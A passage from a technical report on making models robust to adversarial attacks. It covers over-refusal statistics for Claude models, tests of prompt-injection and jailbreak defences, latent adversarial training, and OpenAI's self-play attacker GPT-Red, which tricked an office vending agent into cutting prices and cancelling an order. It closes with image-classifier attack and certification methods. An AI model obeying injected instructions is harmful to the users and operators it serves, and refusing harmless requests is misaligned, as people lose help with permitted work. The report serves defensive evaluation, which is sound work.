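The method can also make a model refuse too much. If the training data contained only harmful requests, a model that refused everything would score perfectly. Developers therefore need to include harmless requests, especially ones that resemble attacks, and to penalise refusals of them. This doesn't always prevent over-refusal. Anthropic reports that on cybersecurity-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more often, which would be a nuisance for an engineer seeking help to test the utility's own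 network. By contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

### How defences trained on fixed attacks held up

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Three relied on prompts, three on training, four on filters and two on secrets the attacker supposedly doesn't know. For each defence, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work. Their options included a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, an evolutionary search that kept and reworded the most promising attempts, and a competition with over 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

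The three defences based on training did no better than the rest. Meta SecAlign, which trains a model to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks against agents. The evolutionary search raised that to 96%. StruQ, another defence against prompt injection, failed in every case tested. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, also failed in every case on a standard set of harmful requests.

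The researchers deliberately gave themselves plenty of computing power, so these results show that the defences can fail but give little indication of how hard they would be for a real attacker to break. Still, the gap between 2% and 96% is hard to dismiss. The researchers compare these failures with early adversarial training on images, where training on weak or precomputed attacks also failed against adaptive ones, and argue that the attack has to run inside the training loop.

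### Latent adversarial training

One way to do that without searching over words is to attack the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. These are continuous, so PGD works on them. This method is usually called *latent adversarial training*.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) treats the model as two parts. The first part, f, turns the text into activations, and the second, g, turns the activations into an output. Each training prompt x comes with a harmless response y and a harmful one ỹ. In outline, the attack looks for the bounded change to the activations that makes the harmful response most likely:

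$$\delta_i=\underset{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\ L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

The developer then trains the model to give the harmless response in spite of that change:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

A separate set of harmless prompts helps preserve the model's ordinary behaviour.

The compute required, relative to ordinary training, should be no more than for PGD training of a classifier with the same number of steps. It can be less, because the layers before the attacked one need to run only once per prompt, and each attack step then passes through only the later layers.

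The formula has an ε again, but this one is hard to interpret. Some changes to the activations within this budget may not correspond to any possible text, so the model may lose some usefulness by learning to resist impossible attacks. A cleverly written prompt may move the activations further than ε allows. And because activations have different scales in different models and layers, the same ε can mean a strong attack on one model and a weak one on another. An assessor could confirm from the logs that the training took place, but couldn't determine from ε which prompts the model can withstand.

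### Training against an attacker that also learns

The other way to put attacks in the training loop is to train a second language model to write them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes doing this for the company's browser agent. The attacker model could try a draft injection in a simulator, read the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the draft before submitting it. This gave it an advantage over real attackers, who don't see the agent's reasoning. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks that worked and released the updated model to all users.

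GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, does this on a much larger scale. Wallace and colleagues cite the results of Nasr, who is also one of their co-authors, when they explain why fixed collections of attacks aren't enough. Their method is self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks (the defenders) learn at the same time:

1. Choose a task, a defender, a harmful goal and one place where the attacker may write, such as the body of an email.
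2. Let the attacker draft an attack, try it on the defender, read the result and revise, until it submits a final version.
3. Reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by altering text that a real attacker couldn't reach, and give the attacker no reward for it.
4. Insert the final attack and let the defender carry on with its task.
5. Reward the attacker for achieving the harmful goal, and the defender for resisting the attack and completing the task.
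6. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

Rewarding the defender for finishing the task discourages it from refusing everything. For jailbreaks, a grader scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker tries to raise the score and the defender tries to lower it.

Early runs with a single defender often went wrong because the attacker settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training the attacker against many defenders with different strengths forced it to look for each one's weakness. In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders trained by self-play improved faster and became more robust than defenders trained against attackers that didn't learn. This is the clearest evidence for the method, because OpenAI's other results all compare production models that differ in many ways.

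OpenAI tested the finished attacker, GPT-Red, against an older model, GPT-5.1, in rebuilt scenarios from a public red-teaming competition. According to the company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Some of that gap probably comes from being able to test drafts on the defender. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could test drafts first. GPT-Red also tricked a real vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office into cutting prices and cancelling a customer's order.

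OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's training had finished by then, so this last stage wasn't full self-play.

Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, and each trial attack requires the defender to work through part of a task. A small supplier adapting an open model for a utility couldn't do this, but it could start from a model that already had such training. Under the threat model, GPT-Red could alter only one tool response or a few unprivileged files, so the defender wasn't trained against an attacker who controls several sources at once. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks.

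### What developers report

The improvements in OpenAI's own tests are large. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning so that it treats the attacker's text as its own conclusions, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. For indirect injections, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average attack success rate of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its published account of the model's tests and safeguards, reports that continued training of the same kind reduced this rate to 0.21%. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones.

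Much of this evidence comes from attacks by GPT-Red, which also wrote training attacks for these models. But Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on only the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half, and they left coding agents out of the training entirely. On these harder tests, the model resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks. Some test items were ambiguous or badly labelled, so 100% wasn't always possible. The model also resisted every attack in a data set written by human red-teamers, after the researchers corrected one grading error. However, the red-teamers had written those attacks against other models, and Nasr and colleagues consider this kind of fixed test misleading.

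Anthropic's figures come from tests under different conditions. The table shows OpenAI's results alongside some of Anthropic's, which were reported by The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and by the technology news site VentureBeat. Gray Swan is a security company that runs tests for several developers.

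| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Same | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Same | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
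| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect injection | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Same | Average per attempt | 0.21% |

The 2.0% figure for Opus 5 allows 15 attempts, while the 0.21% figure for GPT-6 Astra is an average over single attempts by a different attacker on different tasks, so the two figures do not show that Opus 5 is easier to attack.

Nor can anyone convert one kind of figure into the other. Suppose that an attack in scenario i succeeds with probability pᵢ on each attempt, and that attempts are independent. The share of m scenarios that an attacker breaks within k attempts is then:

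$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^k\Big]$$

Two models tested on 100 scenarios could both have an average attack success rate of 1% per attempt. If one model has a 1% chance of failing in every scenario, 100 attempts at each will break about 63% of them. If the other always fails in one scenario and never in the rest, 100 attempts will still break only 1%. The Opus 4.5 figures fall between these two cases. If every scenario had the same 4.7% rate, at least one attack would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in 100. The reported rate for 100 attempts was 63%, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder to break than others.

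An agent's robustness also depends on its environment. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but did badly with a graphical interface. It also reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. Either the newer model is less robust in coding environments or the test became harder, and these figures are not enough to determine which.

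Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on indirect prompt injections in 2025 and tested it with adaptive attacks. Wallace and colleagues group that work with earlier systems that either prompted a model to write attacks or trained one on narrow goals in a few settings. Google says it continuously searches for new attacks on its Workspace office software, using human red-teamers and internal and external programmes. This describes a process, so a buyer can't compare it with a success rate.

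A ranking of models is more meaningful when they all face the same tasks and attackers. Dziemian (2026) describes a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made over 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least some of the time. Developers can train on last year's competition, however, so the organisers need new attacks each time.

### What a requirement could use instead of ε

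For text, a requirement has to describe the attacker's opportunities, since it can't limit the size of the change to the input. The number of attempts is the easiest part to specify. OpenAI's tests with multi-turn jailbreaks already do this, and the model passes a test case only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. For the utility's email agent, the number should reflect how many emails an outsider could send before someone noticed.

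A requirement needs to be equally precise about the attacker's access. It could state which inputs the attacker can write to, whether they know how the defence works, and whether they see only the agent's final actions or also its reasoning and the probabilities it assigns to words. The comparison of GPT-5.5 with and without test queries shows how much access can change the result. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of the defences.

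The requirement could set minimums for time and computing power, such as a number of days for a team of experts or a number of hours on a stated set of processors. Nasr and colleagues say that a defence that can be broken by a cluster of graphics processors running for 24 hours shouldn't count as truly secure. The requirement would also have to specify what counts as a successful attack, who checks the grader, and whether outside safeguards are switched on. A minimum completion rate on ordinary tasks, with and without attacks, would stop a supplier from passing with an agent that refuses most of its work.

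The number of test cases limits what a good result can prove. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discusses a case in which 6,000 attempts failed, and says that training has made these attacks much harder. If those attempts were independent, the same calculation would put the rate below about 0.05%, but only for attackers of the same skill using similar methods. Willison points out that a more sophisticated attack might still succeed, and he advises against deploying a system in which a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

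## Testing and certifying the result

When every attack on a model fails, the model may be robust, or the tester may have attacked it badly. Researchers have spent years learning to tell these two cases apart for classifiers, and they learned many of their methods from mistakes in published work.

Testers usually cannot compute a model's exact robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that the problem is NP-hard under the usual perturbation budgets, even for a single-layer network, so no efficient general method is known. Testers can instead bound robust accuracy from both sides. Each successful attack proves that the model fails on one input, so attacks give an upper bound. Certificates give a lower bound by proving that no allowed change to an input alters the model's answer.

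A sensible order of testing starts with the cheap tests:

1. Measure clean accuracy, next to that of an ordinary model of the same design.
2. Run a standard set of gradient-based attacks with fixed settings, so that the results are comparable with those of other models.
3. Run attacks that don't use gradients. If they succeed where the gradient-based attacks failed, the second stage overstated the model's robustness.
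4. Have experts design adaptive attacks for this particular model, with full knowledge of how it works.
5. Compute certificates, if the model and the budget allow it.

A model that does badly at one stage doesn't need to go on to the next.

### Gradient masking

A model masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't help an attacker find them. PGD then fails for reasons unrelated to robustness, and an attacker who searches another way can still succeed.

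The two-feature classifier from the section on training shows how easily this can happen. It had weights (2, −1) and gave the input (0.5, 0.3) a score of 0.7. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can lower the score by 0.9, to −0.2, which changes the answer. If the developer multiplies both weights by 1,000, every decision stays the same, but this input now scores 700. The gradient of the loss is then proportional to 1/(1 + e⁷⁰⁰), or about 10⁻³⁰⁴, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so PGD stays where it started. Yet about 3% of random points within the budget change the answer, so 100 random guesses would probably find one.

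Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that nearly every entry of a published CIFAR-10 model's gradient was zero, which made PGD useless. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can cause masking, and a way around each:

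- The defence includes a step without a usable derivative, such as rounding the input. The attacker runs the model normally but substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient.
- The defence changes the input or the network at random, so any single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- The defence passes the input through a very long computation, such as repeated clean-up, and the gradient vanishes or explodes. The attacker rewrites the problem so that they search only among inputs that the clean-up leaves alone.

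They also list signs that should make a tester suspicious:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points per input, finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

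These checks need only a few extra runs, so a test report could reasonably include all of them. Athalye and colleagues warn that the checks may not catch every case.

Talluri tried to automate this step. AUTO-ART runs a quick screen before the expensive attacks and flags a model when at least two of three signals suggest masking: the average size of the gradient, the gap between white-box and black-box results, and the gradient's sensitivity to noise. Talluri reports a 92% detection rate on 12 known cases, but chose the threshold for the first signal to reach that rate on those same cases. That signal triggers when the gradient is large, so it would miss the model with multiplied weights, whose gradient is zero. The screen may help decide which models to examine first, but it can't yet replace the manual checks.

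### How published defences failed

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks completely defeated six of these seven, cutting accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly defeated the other, which kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. Some of the papers had combined their defence with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defence alone.

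The other two were forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about what they originally reported. The second, which trains partly on adversarial examples made against an earlier model, kept 15% against perturbations about half as large.

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no papers did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues picked 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and defeated all of them, although almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. Most of the defences were no more robust than the undefended model.

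Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample isn't random. But all 13 had passed peer review, and the researchers didn't drop any after seeing the results. They contacted the developers of the defences, and all but one group replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to attack the defences they tested. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, which had often reused an attack designed for another defence. Other papers had used attacks that maximised a quantity that didn't correspond to fooling the model, so even a perfect search could have failed. Many papers had also claimed that their defence worked better when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because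 the attack used during training couldn't reliably find adversarial examples against the added defence.

No single attack would have defeated all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, though that may be changing. Talluri describes a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues in which language-model agents broke up to 75% of defences written as exercises, but no more than 21% of defences in real research code. Agents have improved a lot since then, so those figures are probably out of date. For now, a requirement for adaptive testing should specify who designs the attacks and how much time and access they get, as it would for a language model.

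### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that a tester has no settings to get wrong. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the inputs that survived the ones before:

1. A version of PGD that maximises the usual cross-entropy loss.
2. The same method with a different loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
3. An attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class.
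4. Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes to square patches, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

The first three take 100 steps per run. The PGD version starts with a step size of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point so far. With a fixed step size, the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so Croce and Hein argue that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. A clause that specified only "100-step PGD" would rely on that measure.

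The second loss avoids the masking in the example with multiplied weights:

$$L_{\text{ratio}}=\frac{s_{\text{wrong}}-s_{\text{true}}}{s_{\text{first}}-s_{\text{third}}}$$

Here s_true is the model's score for the correct class and s_wrong is the highest score of any wrong class, so the numerator rises as the correct class's lead shrinks. The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change the loss, because the factor cancels. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best version of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy loss. Under the improved PGD, it was 54.0% with the same loss and 48.5% with the new one. Changing the loss therefore reduced robust accuracy much more than improving the search did.

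Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. They call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences, not the ultimate attack.

Parts of it don't transfer to grid data. The new loss needs at least three classes, and its targeted version needs four, so neither works unchanged on a detector that outputs only "attack" or "no attack". A list of voltage features also has no square patches, so the tester would have to choose a different black-box attack.

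RobustBench, the leaderboard built on AutoAttack, fixes the test images, how perturbation size is measured and the maximum size allowed, and its organisers run the test themselves. AutoAttack flags results that may be unreliable, and the leaderboard also shows any lower robust accuracy found by an outside attack. For the top three models in 2021, outside attacks lowered robust accuracy by no more than 0.06 points. This suggests that for well-studied kinds of adversarial training, the standard test gives results close to those of stronger attacks.

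Croce and colleagues kept the RobustBench benchmark reliable by excluding models that have zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimisation loop on each input. An assessor can't exclude a product for these reasons. Decision trees, for instance, have zero gradients almost everywhere because their output changes in jumps. For such models, black-box and adaptive attacks are the main test.

The leaderboard also leaves out certificates and most kinds of change. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small changes in every pixel as necessary but not sufficient. In Talluri's results section, robustness drops by an average of 23.5 points from the leaderboard's own measure to the worst of five kinds of change. The abstract describes that figure as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, which the results section gives as 11.2 points.

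### Faulty attack code

Even a well-designed attack may have bugs in its code. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports results from AttackBench, a benchmark that tests the attacks themselves. It covers 102 attacks on nine networks and two image collections, and gives each attack the same number of passes through the model.

For each network, AttackBench plots a curve of the lowest robust accuracy that any attack achieved at each budget. An attack's optimality is how close it comes to that curve on average, where 100% means it matches the curve.

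The improved PGD attack from AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library, AdvLib, but 26% in another, ART. Cinà and colleagues say such differences often come from small details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. They also found attacks that crashed under certain conditions or mishandled class labels.

A supplier could therefore use the weaker version in good faith and report a robust accuracy that is far too high. A requirement should name the library and version as well as the attack. The tester could also check the code first by running it on a public model whose robust accuracy is well established.

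### Finding the smallest change that works

AutoAttack tests one budget at a time. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest change to each input that causes an error, so one run estimates robust accuracy at every budget. This would be useful for a grid model, since engineers may not agree on a budget until they have worked out what an attacker could do to the meters.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) combined several of these attacks, starting with seven methods and variants with random restarts or chosen target classes. A simple procedure built the combination by repeatedly giving more computation to whichever attack improved the result most per query, stopping at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per input. A query is one forward or backward pass through the model. The researchers used 17 robust models to build the combinations and another 13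 to test them, with 1,000 images per model.

The researchers scored the attacks much as AttackBench does. With 12,000 queries, the new combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 test models for ℓ2 changes and on 10 for ℓ∞ changes. But the researchers built both the combinations and the best-known curve from the same pool of attacks, which favours the combinations. They also had to estimate AutoAttack's curve from about ten budgets.

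The results were more mixed at the standard budgets, which AutoAttack was designed for. For ℓ2 changes, the new combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models. The largest difference was on an ImageNet model whose robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new combinations. For ℓ∞ changes, they matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13, and AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average. Testers therefore have little reason to replace AutoAttack for a single ℓ∞ budget.

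The full curves also show how much a ranking depends on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places. The model that ranked first for ℓ∞ changes was in the bottom half for the three other measures of size.

Minimum-norm attacks can also save time when comparing two products. More queries can only lower a model's curve, so if a candidate's curve after 4,000 queries is already below a rival's after 12,000, the buyer can reject it without further testing. However, every attack in the pool uses gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that their method doesn't give a faithful result for models with masked gradients.

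### The canary audit

All these tests report averages over ordinary inputs. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, wanted to expose a model's weakest points instead. They borrowed canaries from privacy research, where auditors plant unusual records in the training data to see what information about them the model leaks. Their canaries are training images with deliberately wrong labels.

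The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and went like this:

1. Train a reference model on the unaltered data.
2. For each training image, find the runner-up class, which is the wrong class with the highest score.
3. Estimate how far an attacker could reduce the true class's lead over the runner-up.
4. Take the 500 most fragile images, which make up 1% of the training set, and change their labels to the runner-up class.
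5. Adversarially train a new model from scratch on the altered data.
6. Keep the canaries that the new model assigns to the wrong label, and attack each one to try to bring back its true class.

The estimate in the third step is:

$$s(x)=m(x)-\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x m(x)\rVert_1$$

Here m is the true class's lead, and the second term is the most an attacker could reduce that lead if the model were linear. In the two-feature example, the same calculation gave ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A low s means the image is probably close to the boundary between two classes.

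With PGD training, the new model learned the wrong label for 337 of the 500 canaries. A 20-step attack at ε = 8/255 made it predict the true class for 307 of them (91.10%). An attack with the same number of steps and budget changed the model's answer on only 36.82% of the ordinary test images it had classified correctly. Jung and Szyller conclude that the canaries expose failures that standard tests largely miss.

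The two percentages count different events, however. The ordinary attack turns a right answer into a wrong one, while the audit attack turns a wrong answer back into the right one. In the fault classifier, the audit attack might take a zone 2 fault that someone had mislabelled as zone 3 and find a small change to the voltages that makes the model answer "zone 2" again. That would show that the wrong answer was easy to reverse, but it would give little indication of how easily an attacker could make the model misplace a fault that it had located correctly.

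The canaries were also fragile to begin with. Jung and Szyller checked the effect of this by pairing each canary with an ordinary training image of the same class and similar fragility, whose label they left alone:

| | Canaries | Matched ordinary images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of images | 500 | 500 |
| Model predicts the runner-up class | 67.4% | 23.8% |
| Of those, attack restores the true class | 91.10% | 99.16% |
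| Average change needed | 3.87/255 | 2.82/255 |

When the model misclassified an ordinary image as the runner-up class, the attack reversed the error more often than it did for a canary, and with a smaller change. The wrong labels therefore mainly gave the auditors more wrong answers to attack, as Jung and Szyller acknowledge, and didn't create the fragility. The paper doesn't report how often an attack succeeded on matched images that the model classified correctly, which would be the closest comparison with a real attack.

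Choosing fragile images doesn't explain the high rate either. When Jung and Szyller picked images at random and gave them the runner-up label, the model learned only 13.4% of the wrong labels, but the attack still reversed 85% of the ones it learned. This suggests the rate is high mostly because the audit tests wrong answers, which seem easy to reverse in adversarially trained models.

The results for three training methods raise another problem. MART is a variant of adversarial training that puts extra weight on examples the model gets wrong.

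| Training method | Robust accuracy | Ordinary attack success | Wrong labels learned | Canaries restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training | 51.3% | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

The attack restored the fewest canaries under TRADES, but TRADES also learned nearly all the wrong labels, so the low restoration rate may reflect firmer memorisation rather than greater robustness. Another experiment supports this reading. When Jung and Szyller put ten copies of each canary into the training data, the model learned more of the wrong labels and the attack reversed far fewer of them, 36% compared with 66% for a single copy. Robust accuracy fell slightly, from 51.4% to 49.5%. A buyer who treated a low restoration rate as a sign of robustness could end up rewarding memorisation.

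The main result was consistent when repeated. Across three training runs with different random seeds, the restoration rate for PGD training stayed between 88% and 91%, and changing the reference model made little difference. The audit also gave high restoration rates on other image sets and network designs, although on ImageNet the models learned only 2% to 15% of the wrong labels.

The biggest practical obstacle is retraining. The assessor needs the supplier's training data and code, and the audited model isn't the one the supplier planned to sell. With 1% canaries, clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.2%. The attack itself took 36 seconds, but each PGD training run took about 83 minutes on one high-end processor. This version of the audit needs two runs, including one for the reference model, which is feasible for a small classifier. An operator could use the audit to examine a training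 recipe, then train a clean model for use.

An assessor can probably get much of the benefit without planting canaries. The same formula ranks ordinary inputs by fragility, and a minimum-norm attack directly measures how small a change can fool the model on each one. The test report could then give separate results for the most fragile inputs, such as the weakest 1% or the weakest fault type.

### Certificates from randomised smoothing

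Even a thorough attack leaves open whether a better one exists. Certified robustness settles that question for a given input and budget. Randomised smoothing does so by adding noise:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and take the most common answer.
3. Calculate a lower limit, p, on the probability that the classifier gives this answer on a noisy copy.
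4. If p is above one half, compute the certified radius:

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58, so no change to the input with an ℓ2 length below 0.58 can alter the smoothed answer. The radius falls to 0.32 at p = 0.9 and to zero at p = 0.5.

The method works because a small shift of the input barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies. If the model gives almost all of the copies the same answer, it will still give most of them that answer after the shift.

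The number of copies limits the radius that can be certified. Jung and Szyller used 100 copies to choose the answer and 10,000 to estimate p, with at most a 0.1% chance that the estimate was too high. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the estimate can be no higher than 0.9993, so the radius can't exceed 0.80. With 1,000 copies for the estimate, the limit is 0.62.

A certified radius of 0.58 is small for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, three times that radius. The fault classifier has only 48 features, so changing each by 0.04, the budget Ardito and colleagues used, gives a length of 0.28. Noise with σ = 0.12 could certify that budget at p = 0.99, but the classifier would have to stay accurate under noise with a standard deviation three times the attack's change to each feature.

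A certificate from randomized smoothing applies only to the smoothed classifier, so an operator has to run the model on many noisy copies of the input for every decision. That may be acceptable when deciding whether to send out a repair crew, but not for a protection system that must act within milliseconds.

### Certificates from interval bounds

Interval bound propagation gives certificates without random sampling. It replaces each input number with the range of values an attacker could give it, then computes the resulting range at every layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest for every other class, no attack within the budget can succeed.

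For the input (0.5, 0.3) with a budget of 0.2, the first feature lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.1 and 0.5. The score 2x₁ − x₂ therefore lies between 0.1 and 1.3. It is always positive, which proves that the answer can't change.

With more layers, the ranges become too wide. Suppose a network first computes a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, and then outputs a − b. For the same input, a lies between 0.4 and 1.2, and b between −0.2 and 0.6. The method treats a and b separately, so it puts the output between −0.2 and 1.4 and can't rule out a negative score. But a − b equals 2x₂, which always lies between 0.2 and 1.0. The method's range is too wide because it doesn't account for a and b depending on the same inputs.

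Developers can reduce this problem by training the network to keep its ranges narrow. CROWN-IBP, a widely used version, also tracks some of the relationships between values, which gives tighter bounds. (ISO has a standard on formal methods, which the next section covers.)

Jung and Szyller trained the same type of network with CROWN-IBP and with PGD training. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the CROWN-IBP model had 35.9% clean accuracy and 25.8% certified accuracy, which is the share of test images it classified correctly with a proof that no perturbation within the limit would change the result. Its accuracy under attack was about 31%, so its true robust accuracy should lie between 25.8% and about 31%. The PGD-trained model had 84.2% clean accuracy and 49.4% accuracy under attack, but no proof of robustness.

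### Certified and tested accuracy compared

The table puts certified results on CIFAR-10 beside the leading results under attack from the section on training:

| Evidence | Method | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | Leaderboard leader | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Certificate | CROWN-IBP | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 35.9% | 25.8% |
| Attack | Leaderboard leader | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
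| Certificate | AOL | ℓ2, 0.42 | 71.6% | 49.0% |
| Certificate | HyCAS | ℓ2, 0.75 | 85.4% | 44.3% |

AOL belongs to a family of networks designed to limit how fast their output can change with the input. The gap between the model's scores for its chosen class and the runner-up then directly gives a certified radius. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports the AOL figures, and its own networks did better than AOL at the smaller budgets tested. HyCAS, from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), combines several techniques, including random noise, and certified 32.7% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.5.

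The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack comes partly from loose proofs and partly from the restrictions that make a network's robustness provable. The gap is closing slowly. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) raised the best certified accuracy for standard network designs by an average of 0.37 percentage points, but a specialised design called SortNet still did better at a perturbation size of 8/255. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey, reports that training on artificially generated images can raise certified accuracy by up to eight points.

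The size of model that can be certified depends on the method. AUTO-ART uses a precise bound-propagation tool only for networks with fewer than a million parameters. *LipNeXt* scaled the restricted designs up to about a billion parameters. Randomised smoothing works with a network of any size because it needs only the network's answers, but it can be slow. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) found that the strongest smoothing methods on ImageNet, which first clean the noisy copies with an image generator, took 9 to 12 times as long as its own method.

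Faulty software can also produce wrong certificates. Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verification tools, and Jung and Szyller cite work showing that rounding errors can break a guarantee. In the canary audit, though, no attack succeeded within a certified radius. The radii were much smaller for canaries, averaging 0.06 under randomised smoothing, compared with 0.45 for ordinary images.

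Many industrial classifiers are far smaller than image networks. With 48 features and a small network, the fault classifier should be well within the size that the more precise methods can handle. A certificate for it would hold regardless of which voltages the grid can physically produce, because it would cover every change within the budget, whether physically possible or not.

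## What existing standards and laws require

An operator buying the fault classifier could write its own tests into the contract, but citing a law or standard that already requires such tests would be easier. The operator would need to know whether it mentions adversarial training, whether its clauses are binding, whether it sets a metric or a pass mark, and how anyone checks conformity.

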